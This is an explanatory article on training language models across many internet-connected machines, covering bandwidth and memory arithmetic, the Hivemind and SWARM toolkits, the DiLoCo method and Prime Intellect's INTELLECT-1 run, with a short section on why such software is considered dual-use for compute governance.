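# Training AI models on home computers over the internet: open-source frameworks and the dispute over covert use

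## Why training over home internet connections is hard

Decentralized training means training one AI model over the internet on machines that belong to many parties. Most developers of large models, each working alone, instead fill a building with thousands of identical chips, connect them with special cabling and run them as one computer. A handful of open-source projects have built software for decentralized training, and three startups, Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research, have used the approach to train language models with billions of parameters. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from the research organization Epoch AI, describes the hope that thousands of small data centers or individuals could pool their spare capacity for a training run larger than any of them could manage alone.

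The main difficulty is the slow connection between machines. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, reports that data-center networks can carry over 400 gigabits per second, while decentralized training has less than 10. A home connection usually offers a small fraction of even that. How much this matters depends on what the machines have to send each other during training.

### What happens in one training step

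A language model uses a very long list of numbers, its parameters, to turn a stretch of text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training adjusts those numbers. Hugging Face's guide *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* divides each training step on a single graphics card, or GPU, into three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes the text layer by layer and makes a prediction. The backward pass works back through the layers from the error in that prediction to compute the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to change the model to reduce its error. Software called the optimizer then uses the gradient to update the parameters, and the next step begins with new text.

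Each step uses a batch of text, typically 4 to 60 million tokens for recent language models, and a full run takes many steps. By Epoch AI's count, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, or roughly 235,000 steps.

No single card can process that much text in a useful time, so developers divide the work. The simplest way is data parallelism. Every node (one participant's machine, or a group of machines on a fast local link) holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch, so each computes a different gradient. If each node applied its own gradient, the copies would drift apart and the run would end with many half-trained models instead of one. To prevent this, the nodes average their gradients in an operation called all-reduce, which gives every node the same result. *How to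 Parallelize a Transformer for Training* explains that in the standard scheme this happens at the end of every step, before any parameter changes. If the shares are equal, the average is the same gradient that one machine would have computed from the whole batch, so dividing the work this way doesn't reduce the model's quality.

Training a model across home computers requires a lot of communication. The gradient has as many values as the model has parameters, and every node has to send and receive it at every step. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) give the example of a node that needs 4 seconds to process its share of a batch. If synchronizing takes 1 second, the run spends 20% of its time on communication. If synchronizing takes 60 seconds, their example figure for the public internet, the chips do useful work 6.25% of the time.

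### The bandwidth arithmetic

Exchanging a large model's gradient over a home connection takes longer than sixty seconds. Epoch AI estimates how large a model can be if each exchange lasts at most ten minutes, assuming a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps). At that speed, a connection transfers 36 billion bits in ten minutes. Half of that goes to sending and half to receiving, which leaves 18 billion bits for the gradient. At 32 bits per number, this is enough for a model with about 600 million parameters (562 million before rounding), which is very small for a language model by current standards.

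For a model like DeepSeek-V3, one exchange means moving 671 billion 32-bit numbers twice over the same 60 Mbps line, which takes about 8 days. At that rate, a run of 235,000 updates would last some 5,000 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for data. Over a 400-gigabit link, the same exchange would take under two minutes.

Is 60 Mbps a fair assumption? Home connections vary so much that no single number is. SpeedOf.Me's *State of Internet Speed H1 2026* (2026) reports 39 Mbps of upload for desktop computers across its worldwide tests, which suggests that Epoch AI's figure is somewhat high. Speeds within the United States alone differ by a factor of almost 18. T-Mobile's home internet service, which runs over the mobile network, had a median upload speed of 18.1 Mbps in the second quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), and customers of AT&T's fiber network had a median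 of 320.65 Mbps in the first half of the year, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Highlights from Ookla’s U.S. Speedtest Connectivity Report* (2026). Putting these speeds into the same two formulas gives:

| Upload speed | Largest model for a ten-minute exchange | Time to train a 671-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 18.1 Mbps (T-Mobile home internet) | 170 million parameters | about 18,000 years |
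| 39 Mbps (desktop computers worldwide) | 370 million | about 8,000 years |
| 60 Mbps (Epoch AI's assumption) | 600 million | about 5,000 years |
| 320.65 Mbps (AT&T Fiber) | 3 billion | about 1,000 years |

Faster home connections help, but not nearly enough. However, the calculation assumes the plain method, which nobody uses to train a large model over the internet. Nodes can instead exchange gradients less often, send only the most important numbers, or use fewer bits for each one. Epoch AI reviewed such techniques and concluded that bandwidth is unlikely to limit the scale of decentralized training any time soon, though it noted that many of them remain untested at scale or in combination.

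### Memory, and splitting the model itself

Data parallelism also assumes that every node has room for the whole model, and home cards often don't. Training takes far more memory than storing the parameters alone. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, a card has to hold each parameter, its gradient and two running statistics, at 4 bytes each. By the count in *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, that comes to 16 gigabytes (GB) for a model with 1 billion parameters and 112 GB for one with 7 billion. Nvidia's H100 data-center chip has 80 GB. The totals for training exclude the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the card also has to keep until the backward pass has used them.

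In the July 2026 survey of computers that run the games platform Steam, 25.9% of users had a graphics card with 16 GB of memory and 25.32% had one with 8 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *16GB GPUs and 8-core CPUs officially become the most popular configs* (2026). Only 5.43% had 24 GB, and more than 4% had 1 GB or less, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). Training a model with about 1 billion parameters therefore fills the most common card's memory before the model has processed any text. Steam users presumably own better cards than the average household.

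Pipeline parallelism gets around this limit by giving each node only some of the model's layers. The first node runs the text through its layers and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the node with the next layers, and so on until the last layer. In the backward pass, the nodes pass gradients for those activations back in reverse order.

The obvious drawback is that the later nodes are idle while the first one works. Engineers call this idle time the bubble, and they shrink it by splitting the batch into small portions, so that the first node can start on the second portion while the second node handles the first. With *p* nodes in the chain and *m* portions, the ratio of idle time to working time is (*p* − 1)/*m*. If four nodes process a single undivided batch, each is idle for three times as long as it works. With 32 portions, the ratio falls to about 9%.

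In data centers, pipeline parallelism suits the slower links between machines because activations cross the network only between consecutive pieces of the model. Home connections are too slow for even this to work well. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, James Snewin of Pluralis Research gives the example of a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 32 layers, where one sequence of about 4,000 tokens produces 67 megabytes of activations at each boundary. Sending them takes roughly 5 seconds at 100 Mbps, or about 3 minutes if the sequence has to cross the network at every layer. InfiniBand, a common data-center network, completes the 3-minute transfer in 180 milliseconds, and training needs hundreds of thousands of such passes.

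Most compression methods for data parallelism shrink the gradients for the parameters. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) points out that these methods are insufficient for a pipeline, which also has to carry activations and their gradients. A network that combines data and pipeline parallelism has to reduce both kinds of traffic.

### Machines that differ, disappear or cheat

A data center also has identical chips that rarely fail and are all controlled by one organization. Software for training on volunteers' machines has to work without any of these advantages.

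Unequal speed is a problem because an all-reduce can't finish until every node has delivered its gradient. Snewin estimates that a T4, an older and weaker Nvidia card, would take 0.25 to 0.35 seconds to do work that an RTX 3090, a gaming card, does in 0.04 to 0.07 seconds. If both get the same amount of work, the faster card sits idle for most of every step. A slow node that holds up the others is called a straggler. A slow connection has the same effect as a slow chip, and even a powerful gaming computer may well have a slow upload connection.

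Nodes also leave without warning, as when someone closes a laptop or wants the graphics card back for a game. Standard training software treats a lost machine as an exception and offers only basic protection against it, whereas a volunteer network has to be built for constant losses. If a node leaves during an all-reduce, the others may end up with an average of only part of the gradient, and their copies of the model begin to diverge. In a pipeline the damage can be worse, because the departing node takes its layers with it, and no text can get through the model unless another node holds the same layers. Nodes that join late need the current parameters before they can contribute, and downloading those over a home connection takes time, during which the model keeps changing.

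Finally, participants may cheat. In a permissionless run, which anyone may join without approval, a participant could avoid the work of computing a gradient by sending random numbers instead. Averaging then spreads the bad contribution to every copy of the model. Others might want to sabotage the run. The obvious check is to redo a participant's work and compare the results, but doing that for everyone would use up the computing power that the volunteers were supposed to add.

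Epoch AI regards slow connections as the serious obstacle and expects that neither unreliable machines nor trust problems will ultimately prevent training at scale. It cites working systems for training on unreliable machines, including SWARM, an early design, but gives no comparable example for trust. Snewin describes the protection in Pluralis's own public run as a weak form of verification that checked the integrity of the code participants were running. Based on these two sources, cheating looks like a less settled problem than unreliable machines.

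### Counting the computation

The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the formula of 6 operations per parameter per token for training. The forward pass takes 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes 4, because it computes a gradient for the parameter and another to pass back to the previous layer. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives the same formula and traces it to papers in which OpenAI and DeepMind tested it experimentally. The formula leaves out some of the work that models do on very long texts.

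Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet on 1 trillion tokens. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, or 6 × 10²² FLOP in total. An RTX 3090 performs at most about 35.6 trillion operations per second at 32-bit precision. At that speed, one card would need 53 years, and a thousand would need less than three weeks if they never had to wait for each other. That speedup is the attraction of pooling home computers, but the cards do have to wait while they exchange data, and how long they wait depends on their bandwidth.

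For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, the rule applies only to the parameters that a token uses. These models are poorly suited to plain data parallelism. Nodes training DeepSeek-V3 this way, for example, would do less computation per token but still have to exchange gradients for all 671 billion parameters.

### Who owns the machines, and what they are

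A model "trained over the internet" may not have been trained on home computers, though news of one tends to suggest otherwise. The machines may use data-center chips or gaming cards, whether one party or many own them.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed from decentralized training by who owns and controls the computers. In distributed training, a company spreads one model across several data centers and controls all of them, so "multi-site training" is a clearer name. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Their example of decentralized training is INTELLECT-1, which had many contributors in many places. Their definition also requires that no central entity coordinate the run, which they say no training protocol had fully achieved by mid-2025. They argue that policy debates often conflate the two kinds of training, though the same technical advances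 serve both.

Most of the largest training runs over the internet, including INTELLECT-1, have used data-center chips, largely because of memory limits. At 16 bytes per parameter, a full copy of a model with 10 billion parameters takes 160 GB, the memory of two H100s or ten of the most common gaming cards. Pluralis's Node-0 run did use consumer hardware, more than 1,700 cards, but had to split the model into pieces to do so. A successful run on rented H100s in several countries is therefore good evidence that slow links are manageable, but much weaker evidence about what gaming cards can do.

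### Why the software counts as dual-use

Much thinking about AI regulation starts from the physical size of large training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an influential paper, argues that computing power is practical to govern because governments can detect, measure and deny access to it, and because few companies supply the chips. Training a large model often takes thousands of specialized chips in one building that draws a lot of electricity. Some laws and proposals therefore attach duties to runs above a compute threshold, measured in FLOP, and depend on being able to find where those runs happen. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. The first condition largely holds today, since most of the world's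 AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers.

Published software for dispersed training calls that condition into question. It is considered dual-use because it has substantial legitimate uses but could also help someone evade the rules. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, consider distributed training as a way for Europe to build advanced models despite a small, fragmented stock of chips and too little power at any single site. Many of the startups' supporters want an alternative to a few dominant companies. But a method that lets a university combine its chips with those of a partner abroad works the same way for any user and any purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if dispersed training keeps scaling, the largest runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. Kryś and colleagues note, however,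 that these methods change where the computation can happen but do not reduce how much of it a model needs.

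## Hivemind and SWARM: the first toolkits for volunteers' machines

Volunteers lent their idle computers to science long before anyone tried to train a large language model this way. Projects such as Folding@home, which simulates proteins, cut their work into pieces that each computer can finish alone. Training a single model is harder to divide because the machines have to keep exchanging results.

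Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) proposed Learning@home, a design for volunteers' machines, in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*. They assumed connections of 100 Mbps in each direction, delays of 20 to 250 milliseconds, and 5–20% of computers failing at least once a day. Each layer of the model consists of many small networks, called experts, spread over the volunteers' machines, and a selector picks a few of them for each input. If one expert doesn't respond, the layer averages the outputs of the others.

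The software that grew out of this prototype has mattered more than its design. In April 2020, Ryabinin, Borzunov and colleagues published *Hivemind* (2020), an open-source library that adds decentralized training to PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks. Its developers still maintain it, with a January 2026 release listed in GitPedia's *Hivemind*.

### Finding the other machines

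Ordinary training software starts with a fixed list of machines. In a volunteer run the list changes constantly, and keeping it on one server would make the whole run depend on that server. Hivemind instead uses a distributed hash table, a lookup table whose entries are stored on the participants' own computers.

Each computer stores some of the table's entries and the addresses of a few other computers. To look up an entry, it sends a request to a computer whose part of the table is closer to that entry, which returns either the entry or the address of a computer that is closer still. The number of requests grows with the logarithm of the number of computers, so a lookup takes at most about 10 requests among a thousand computers and about 20 among a million. The table still works if a few computers are lost. Hivemind's version follows a design called Kademlia, which the file-sharing system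 BitTorrent also uses.

The table holds only short facts, such as which machines are online and how far training has got. Gradients are much too large for it, so machines send them directly to each other.

No central server handles the gradients, but a newcomer still needs the address of at least one participant to join. In *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations*, Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) used Hivemind for a series of training runs and kept a few "backbone" machines with stable connections for newcomers to contact. These machines also stored copies of the model, and at least one had to be online at all times. An inexpensive server without a GPU is enough for this role.

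### One training step

In the system that Diskin and colleagues built, every machine holds a full copy of the model. A step goes as follows:

1. A newcomer downloads the current parameters and optimizer statistics from an up-to-date machine. It then begins to stream the training data, so it can start work before the whole dataset arrives.
2. Each machine computes gradients at its own pace, adds them up, and reports in the shared table how many examples it has processed. A fast card simply gets through more examples than a slow one.
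3. When the total reaches the target batch size, the machines form a group. Each writes its address under an agreed key in the table and reads the addresses that the others have left there.
4. The group averages its gradients.
5. Every machine applies the same average to its copy of the model, and the next step begins.

Hivemind averages gradients using butterfly all-reduce. In a group of four, each machine cuts its gradient into four pieces. The first machine collects everyone's first piece, averages them and sends the result back, while the second machine does the same with the second piece, and so on. Each machine uploads 1.5 times the size of the gradient. In larger groups this rises towards 2 but never reaches it, so adding participants barely increases anyone's traffic.

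If a machine drops out while the group is still computing, the others process a few more examples to fill the batch. If it drops out during the averaging, the others never receive the piece it was responsible for, and in the basic protocol they cannot continue. A machine that reconnects can detect from the table that the others are ahead, and it downloads the latest parameters before continuing.

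### Getting through home routers

All of this assumes that any two machines can contact each other, which home computers usually can't. A home router shares one public internet address among all the devices in the house. It allows outgoing connections but drops unsolicited incoming messages, because it has no record of which device should receive them. Many firewalls block incoming connections too.

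Diskin and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this. The best is hole punching, in which a third machine that both computers can reach tells each one the other's public address. The computers then message each other at about the same time. Because each computer has just contacted the other's address, its router accepts the incoming messages as replies. This doesn't work with every router, since some use a different public address and port for each destination. The paper cites a 2005 finding that almost two thirds of manufacturers sold devices compatible with one common form of the technique.

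If hole punching fails, the two machines can send everything through a relay, another participant that both can reach. As a last resort, a machine can run in client mode, where it opens connections but doesn't accept them. It can contribute gradients but can't average anyone else's. Ordinary participants with public addresses introduce machines to each other and relay their traffic, so the run doesn't need dedicated servers for these tasks either.

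### Averaging in rotating groups

The larger the group, the more likely it is that at least one machine fails during the averaging. If each machine has a 1% chance of failing in any round, a group of 40 gets through a round without a failure about 67% of the time, and a group of 300 only about 5% of the time. Diskin and colleagues report that with several hundred volunteers, most steps had at least one participant with network trouble.

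In *Moshpit SGD*, Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues (2021) proposed averaging in small groups and changing the groups after each round. For example, suppose nine machines hold the numbers 1 to 9. In the first round, the groups are (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and each machine replaces its number with its group's average, which is 2, 5 or 8. In the second round, each new group takes one machine from each old group, so every group averages 2, 5 and 8, and every machine gets 5, the average of all nine original numbers. In the same way, a thousand machines in groups of ten need three rounds.

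In a butterfly all-reduce, each member of a group handles a different piece of the gradient and uses that piece's number as its group key for the next round. Machines that shared a group therefore move to different ones, with no need for a coordinator to assign them.

If a machine fails, only its own group misses a round. The result is then no longer the exact average, but the error shrinks quickly with further rounds. For a simplified version with random groups, the paper proves that each round multiplies the average squared error by

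(*r* − 1)/*N* + *r*/*N*²

where *N* is the number of machines and *r* the number of groups. With random pairs, *r* is half of *N*, so each round roughly halves the error. With groups of ten, it falls to about a tenth.

In experiments, Moshpit SGD trained an image classifier to 75% accuracy 1.3 times as fast as earlier decentralized methods, and sped up the training of a small language model by a factor of 1.5 on interruptible cloud machines. It also lets machines take several training steps between exchanges, and DiLoCo, the method behind INTELLECT-1, relies on the same idea. Diskin and colleagues included rotating groups in their system, but their runs were small and reliable enough that a single group of all participants was always the best choice.

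### Giving each device a suitable job

Since volunteers' machines differ in both computing power and connection speed, Diskin and colleagues let each one compute gradients, average other machines' gradients, or do both, depending on what it is good at. Their software chooses the roles that give the most training steps per second:

steps per second = the smaller of (*S*/*B*) and (*A*/*P*)

Here *S* is the number of examples per second that the computing machines process together, and *B* is the number in a batch. *A* is the rate at which the slowest machine gets averaged gradient values back, and *P* is the number of parameters. The smaller ratio limits the training speed because computing and averaging run at the same time, which means using gradients that are one step old. If the machines could compute three batches a minute but average only once a minute, it would make sense for some of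 them to stop computing and use their whole connection for averaging. The software recalculated the plan about twice a minute, which took less than 50 milliseconds each time.

Assigning roles helps most when the machines are unequal. The researchers combined eight servers on 1 Gbps connections with sixteen workstations that had GTX 1080 Ti gaming cards and 200 Mbps connections. Averaging was 1.9 times as fast with assigned roles as with plain all-reduce. With plain all-reduce, adding the servers made averaging slightly slower than with the workstations alone.

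They also tested sixteen cloud GPUs with connections limited to 50–200 Mbps. Training was about 2.5 times slower than at 25 Gbps, but assigning roles sped it up by 47%. With four helper machines without GPUs and eight part-time machines, training reached 74% of its speed at 25 Gbps.

### The Bengali language model

Diskin and colleagues then tried the system with real volunteers. They chose Bengali, which has over 230 million native speakers but had few pretrained models, and recruited 30 Bengali speakers and 10 others. The model, sahajBERT, learned to fill in missing words in text from Wikipedia and a web collection. Its design, ALBERT, uses the same parameters in every layer, so the model had only 17 million parameters and the volunteers' machines had less gradient data to exchange.

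The volunteers contributed 91 devices, of which 15 to 35 were usually active at once, and the organizers added 16 interruptible cloud GPUs. Each volunteer device averaged 6.95 GB of traffic per hour, or about 15 Mbps. Training took 8 days and was 1.8 times as fast as a comparison run on eight V100 data-center GPUs.

On two Bengali tests, sahajBERT did about as well as XLM-R, a 560-million-parameter model covering 100 languages that its developers had trained on 500 data-center GPUs. sahajBERT scored 95.45 to XLM-R's 96.48 at recognizing names, and 91.97% to XLM-R's 90.05% at sorting news articles. A second group of 14 volunteers trained a model about four times the size of sahajBERT in 22 days. The researchers estimated that this would have taken eight V100s more than three months.

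This was an impressive result for a loosely organized group, but it's weaker evidence about home computers than it may seem. In the launch message, the organizers sent volunteers to free cloud notebooks at Google Colab and Kaggle, and said a local option for those with their own GPU would come later. The paper doesn't give the split between cloud and home machines. The organizers also approved each participant's username, and a central server issued the passes for joining, so the run didn't test how the system would cope with cheats.

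Volunteer training was still much cheaper for the organizers. Diskin and colleagues estimated that eight V100s from a cloud provider would cost $16,898 a month, while a volunteer run of similar power would cost the organizers $257. Each volunteer would also pay $9 to $30 a month for electricity and internet.

### SWARM: a pipeline that can lose machines

All the training runs described so far needed a full copy of the model on every device. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) addressed this limit by making pipeline parallelism work on unreliable machines. SWARM assigns several machines with the same layers to each stage of the pipeline, instead of the usual one, and builds a new route through the machines for each small portion of the batch.

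Programs called trainers, which don't need a GPU, choose the routes. For each stage, a trainer keeps a running total of the time each machine has spent on the work it was sent, and gives the next portion to the machine with the lowest total. If machine A takes half as long as machine B, it gets twice as many portions. The measured time includes network delay, so nearby machines also tend to get more work. When a machine doesn't respond, the trainer stops using it for a few minutes and sends the same portion to another machine on that stage. Once the machines have processed a full batch, those on each stage average their gradients.

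Over time, one stage may lose more machines than the others and become a bottleneck. SWARM therefore compares the stages' queues of waiting work at regular intervals, every five minutes in the main experiment. A machine from the stage with the shortest queues then switches to the stage with the longest, downloads that stage's parameters and resumes work. Training can continue as long as each stage has at least one machine and at least one trainer is running.

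The researchers tested rebalancing in a simulation based on 32 hours of records of cloud machines joining and leaving. Without rebalancing, the pipeline averaged 82.7% of the best possible speed but dropped to 45.4% by the last hour. With rebalancing every five minutes, it averaged 95.8% and ran at 88.9% in the last hour.

### The square-cube law

A pipeline has to send activations at every boundary between stages, which is difficult over slow connections. Ryabinin and colleagues argue that this problem gets smaller as models get wider, meaning that they use more values to represent each token. They call this the square-cube law.

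A stage that multiplies two square matrices with 1,000 rows and columns does about 1,000³, or 1 billion, multiplications and sends on a result of 1,000², or 1 million, numbers. If the width doubles to 2,000, the stage does 8 billion multiplications and sends 4 million numbers, so computation grows eightfold while communication grows only fourfold.

If the original stage computes for 1 second and then sends for 4, it spends 20% of its time computing. Doubling its width raises those times to 8 and 16 seconds, so it computes for a third of the time. After another doubling, both take 64 seconds and the share rises to half. The same thing happens in most of a language model's layers, though the work of comparing tokens with each other grows no faster than the traffic.

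The researchers measured the effect on V100 GPUs with 500 Mbps connections. The table gives the share of time in which the GPUs were working:

| Model layers | No added delay | 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Width 768 | 18.0% | 2.8% |
| Width 4,096 | 32.1% | 14.9% |
| Width 12,288 (as in GPT-3) | 82.1% | 60.2% |
| Width 4,096, three layers per machine, compressed activations | 89.5% | 71.5% |

However, the law describes the share of time lost, and a wider model still sends more data in total. Its layers may also not fit in a home card's memory. A single layer of GPT-3's width has 1.81 billion parameters and, at 16 bytes per parameter, takes about 29 GB to train, more than even a 24 GB gaming card can hold. Home users are therefore more likely to benefit from compression and from putting several narrower layers on one card.

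### Four hundred interruptible GPUs

For the main experiment, Ryabinin and colleagues rented 400 T4 GPUs as interruptible cloud machines, which cost less because the provider can take them back. They spent about four weeks training a language model with 1.01 billion parameters, split into three stages. Each stage applied one set of parameters 16 times in a row, so the model needed as much computation as an ordinary one with 13 billion parameters but had far smaller gradients to average. They also compressed activations and their gradients to 8 bits per number. The model learned at about the same rate as in a comparison run on 128 A100s, which are far more powerful data-center chips.

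In a separate speed test, the 400 T4s processed 17.6 samples per second, 92% of what they would have managed with an infinitely fast network. A group of 56 A100s reached only 66% of its ideal speed, because a slow network slows faster chips more. Together, the two groups processed 27.3 samples per second. With ordinary layers, which don't share parameters, the T4s processed only 8.8 samples per second, or 46% of their ideal speed.

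How much bandwidth this takes is less clear. The paper's abstract gives less than 200 Mbps, but its measurements show that keeping a T4 fully busy took about 318 Mbps of upload and 398 Mbps of download, plus roughly 100 Mbps for averaging and other traffic. Even the lower figure is several times the upload speed of a typical home connection, and the T4s were in data centers. The experiment showed that a pipeline can keep running despite constant interruptions on cheap cloud machines, but not that one can run on gaming computers at home.

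### What later systems kept

These systems are now mostly of historical interest as ways to train a model, because a billion parameters is small for a language model today, but many of their parts are still in use. *Petals* (2022) applied the same collaborative approach to running and fine-tuning existing large models. Pluralis built the software for its Node-0 run on Hivemind's lookup table, direct connections and averaging tools, and took the overall structure, in which trainers route work between stages, from SWARM. Snewin writes that the company couldn't have built its own library without Hivemind, given its limited resources.

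Other parts failed in practice. Moshpit SGD was too slow because it needed several rounds of averaging for each update. It also worked best with 50 to 100 machines per stage, but Pluralis usually had far fewer because a pipeline divides its machines among the stages, and the machines often failed to form groups or average correctly. Pluralis replaced the method with a single round of averaging that continues with the remaining machines if some drop out.

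SWARM's routing put newcomers at the front of the queue so that trainers could quickly learn how fast they were. In Pluralis's run, slow machines joined and left so often that they kept getting work ahead of faster ones, which slowed the whole run. Pluralis fixed this by putting newcomers at the back. Every machine on every stage also shared the same lookup table, which became a bottleneck as the number of participants grew, so Pluralis gave each stage its own.

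## INTELLECT-1: synchronizing rarely instead of constantly

Hivemind and SWARM could keep a training run going while machines joined and left, but in their main experiments the machines still averaged gradients after every batch. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, the nodes worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent several minutes combining their results.

Researchers call this approach local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of improving a model in many small steps. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to 2017 work on training models across people's phones, where each phone trained on its own data and the resulting models were averaged. Most later versions exchanged results at least every 20 steps, too often for slow connections. Douillard's team at Google DeepMind extended the interval to 500 steps.

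### The DiLoCo algorithm

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, is a form of data parallelism that proceeds in rounds:

1. Every node starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each node takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own data, using AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer. Node *i* ends up with its own parameters, θᵢ.
3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to get its pseudo-gradient: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
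4. The *k* nodes average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ)/*k*.
5. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the shared model: new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ).

The simplest outer optimizer just subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the average of the nodes' models. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked poorly. They got the best results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. With their settings, and in the form that common software uses, it works like this:

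new *v* = 0.9 × old *v* + Δ

new θ = old θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × new *v*)

Suppose one parameter starts at 10, and four nodes move it to 9.2, 9.0, 8.8 and 9.0. The average pseudo-gradient is 1. In the first round *v* starts at zero, so the parameter moves by 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33, to 8.67, further than any node moved it. If the nodes lower it by an average of 1 again in the next round, the parameter moves by about 1.9. If they move it in opposite directions, their pseudo-gradients largely cancel out.

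A pseudo-gradient has one number per parameter, just like a gradient, so each exchange is as large as before, but exchanging only once every *H* steps cuts the total traffic *H*-fold. For the 671-billion-parameter model that would take 5,000 years to train over a 60 Mbps line, exchanging every 500 steps reduces the waiting to about ten years. That is still too long, so a model of that size would need compression as well.

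### What rarer exchanges cost

The nodes' models drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them doesn't give the same result as training one model together. To measure the effect, Douillard and colleagues took a 150-million-parameter model that had already trained for 24,000 steps and trained it for 64,000 more. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

| Method | Training time | Exchanges | Perplexity |
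|---|---|---|---|
| One node | 1× | none | 16.23 |
| Eight nodes, data parallelism | 1× | every step | 15.30 |
| Eight nodes, DiLoCo | 1× | every 500 steps | 15.02 |
| One node, eight times as many steps | 8× | none | 14.72 |

With the same amount of computation, DiLoCo did better than ordinary data parallelism, but the run in the last row gave a better model than DiLoCo. DiLoCo saves time and traffic but wastes some of the computation. Douillard and colleagues explain that its shared updates in effect use too large a batch, so the model learns less from each token.

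Perplexity was only 2.9% higher with an exchange every 1,000 steps than with one every 50 steps. Lost messages also had little effect. When each node had a 50% chance of missing any given exchange, perplexity rose by 2.1%, even though the nodes were training on different kinds of text.

Adding nodes helped less and less. Going from 8 nodes to 64 used eight times as much computation but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The researchers also assumed that all nodes run at the same speed, and their largest model had just 400 million parameters.

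### OpenDiLoCo: from paper to software

Google DeepMind tested the algorithm but didn't provide a system that others could run over the internet. Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann built one at Prime Intellect and described it in *OpenDiLoCo* (2024). They used Hivemind's lookup table to coordinate the nodes and its all-reduce to average the pseudo-gradients, so the run had no master node.

They first repeated the 150-million-parameter experiment, this time training from scratch. After 88,000 steps, eight DiLoCo nodes reached a perplexity of 13.73, against 13.68 for data parallelism, but DiLoCo was well behind at the halfway point. It makes slower progress early in training, so a short run may not benefit from eight nodes.

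The team then trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on four nodes. Data parallelism reached a perplexity of 10.52, while DiLoCo reached 10.76 when the nodes synchronized every 125 steps and 11.14 when they synchronized every 500. The longer interval had made almost no difference to the small model's results, but it noticeably worsened the larger model's. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest this was because the larger model trained with bigger batches for fewer steps, so its nodes synchronized fewer times over the whole run.

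A test of the software over real connections used four nodes, each with eight H100s, in Canada, Finland and two US states. Connections between the nodes ranged from 127 to 935 Mbps. The nodes computed for about 67.5 minutes and then exchanged pseudo-gradients for 300 seconds, or 6.9% of the total time. The fastest node also had to wait for the others, because the cloud machines ran at slightly different speeds despite having the same GPUs.

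### PRIME: compression and changing membership

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes PRIME, a new framework that Prime Intellect wrote to train a model ten times as large. Each node was a server with eight H100 GPUs, which split one copy of the model and communicated constantly over fast local links. PRIME used DiLoCo to synchronize the nodes.

PRIME also compresses the pseudo-gradients from 32 bits per number to 8. For each block of numbers, it divides the range within six standard deviations of the mean into 256 equal intervals. A node sends only the index of the interval each value falls in, and the receiver replaces each index with the average of the values in that interval. The nodes add the values at 32 bits, since adding the rounded codes directly would lose precision.

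INTELLECT-1's nodes synchronized every 100 steps, so the two savings together reduced traffic by a factor of 400. An interval of 500 steps would have raised the factor to 2,000, but the team chose the shorter interval to be safe.

The nodes pass their data around a ring, so the slowest link holds up the whole exchange. In the first days of the run, fast connections would suddenly slow down for no apparent reason. PRIME therefore measures the bandwidth between nodes in the background and orders the ring so that its slowest link is as fast as possible.

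PRIME lets nodes leave at any time. Each node sends a signal every 2 seconds, and the system removes any node that sends none for 6 seconds. If a node fails during an exchange, the others try again without it.

Joining is harder because the newcomer needs the current model. The team first let newcomers download it from another node while training continued, but the model's error rose briefly when they began contributing, so the team paused the whole run for each transfer instead. A transfer took 30 to 60 minutes, which was acceptable because new nodes joined only every few days. In a volunteer network where people come and go by the hour, pauses of that length would stop training almost completely.

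### The INTELLECT-1 run

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 from October 10 to November 22, 2024. The model has 10 billion parameters and follows the design of Meta's Llama 3. It trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The run began with 4 nodes and grew to as many as 14, or 112 H100 GPUs, in up to eight data centers across North America, Europe and Asia.

A hundred local steps took about 38 minutes. Jaghouar and colleagues report how the length of the exchange depended on where the nodes were:

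| Location of nodes | Median exchange time | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

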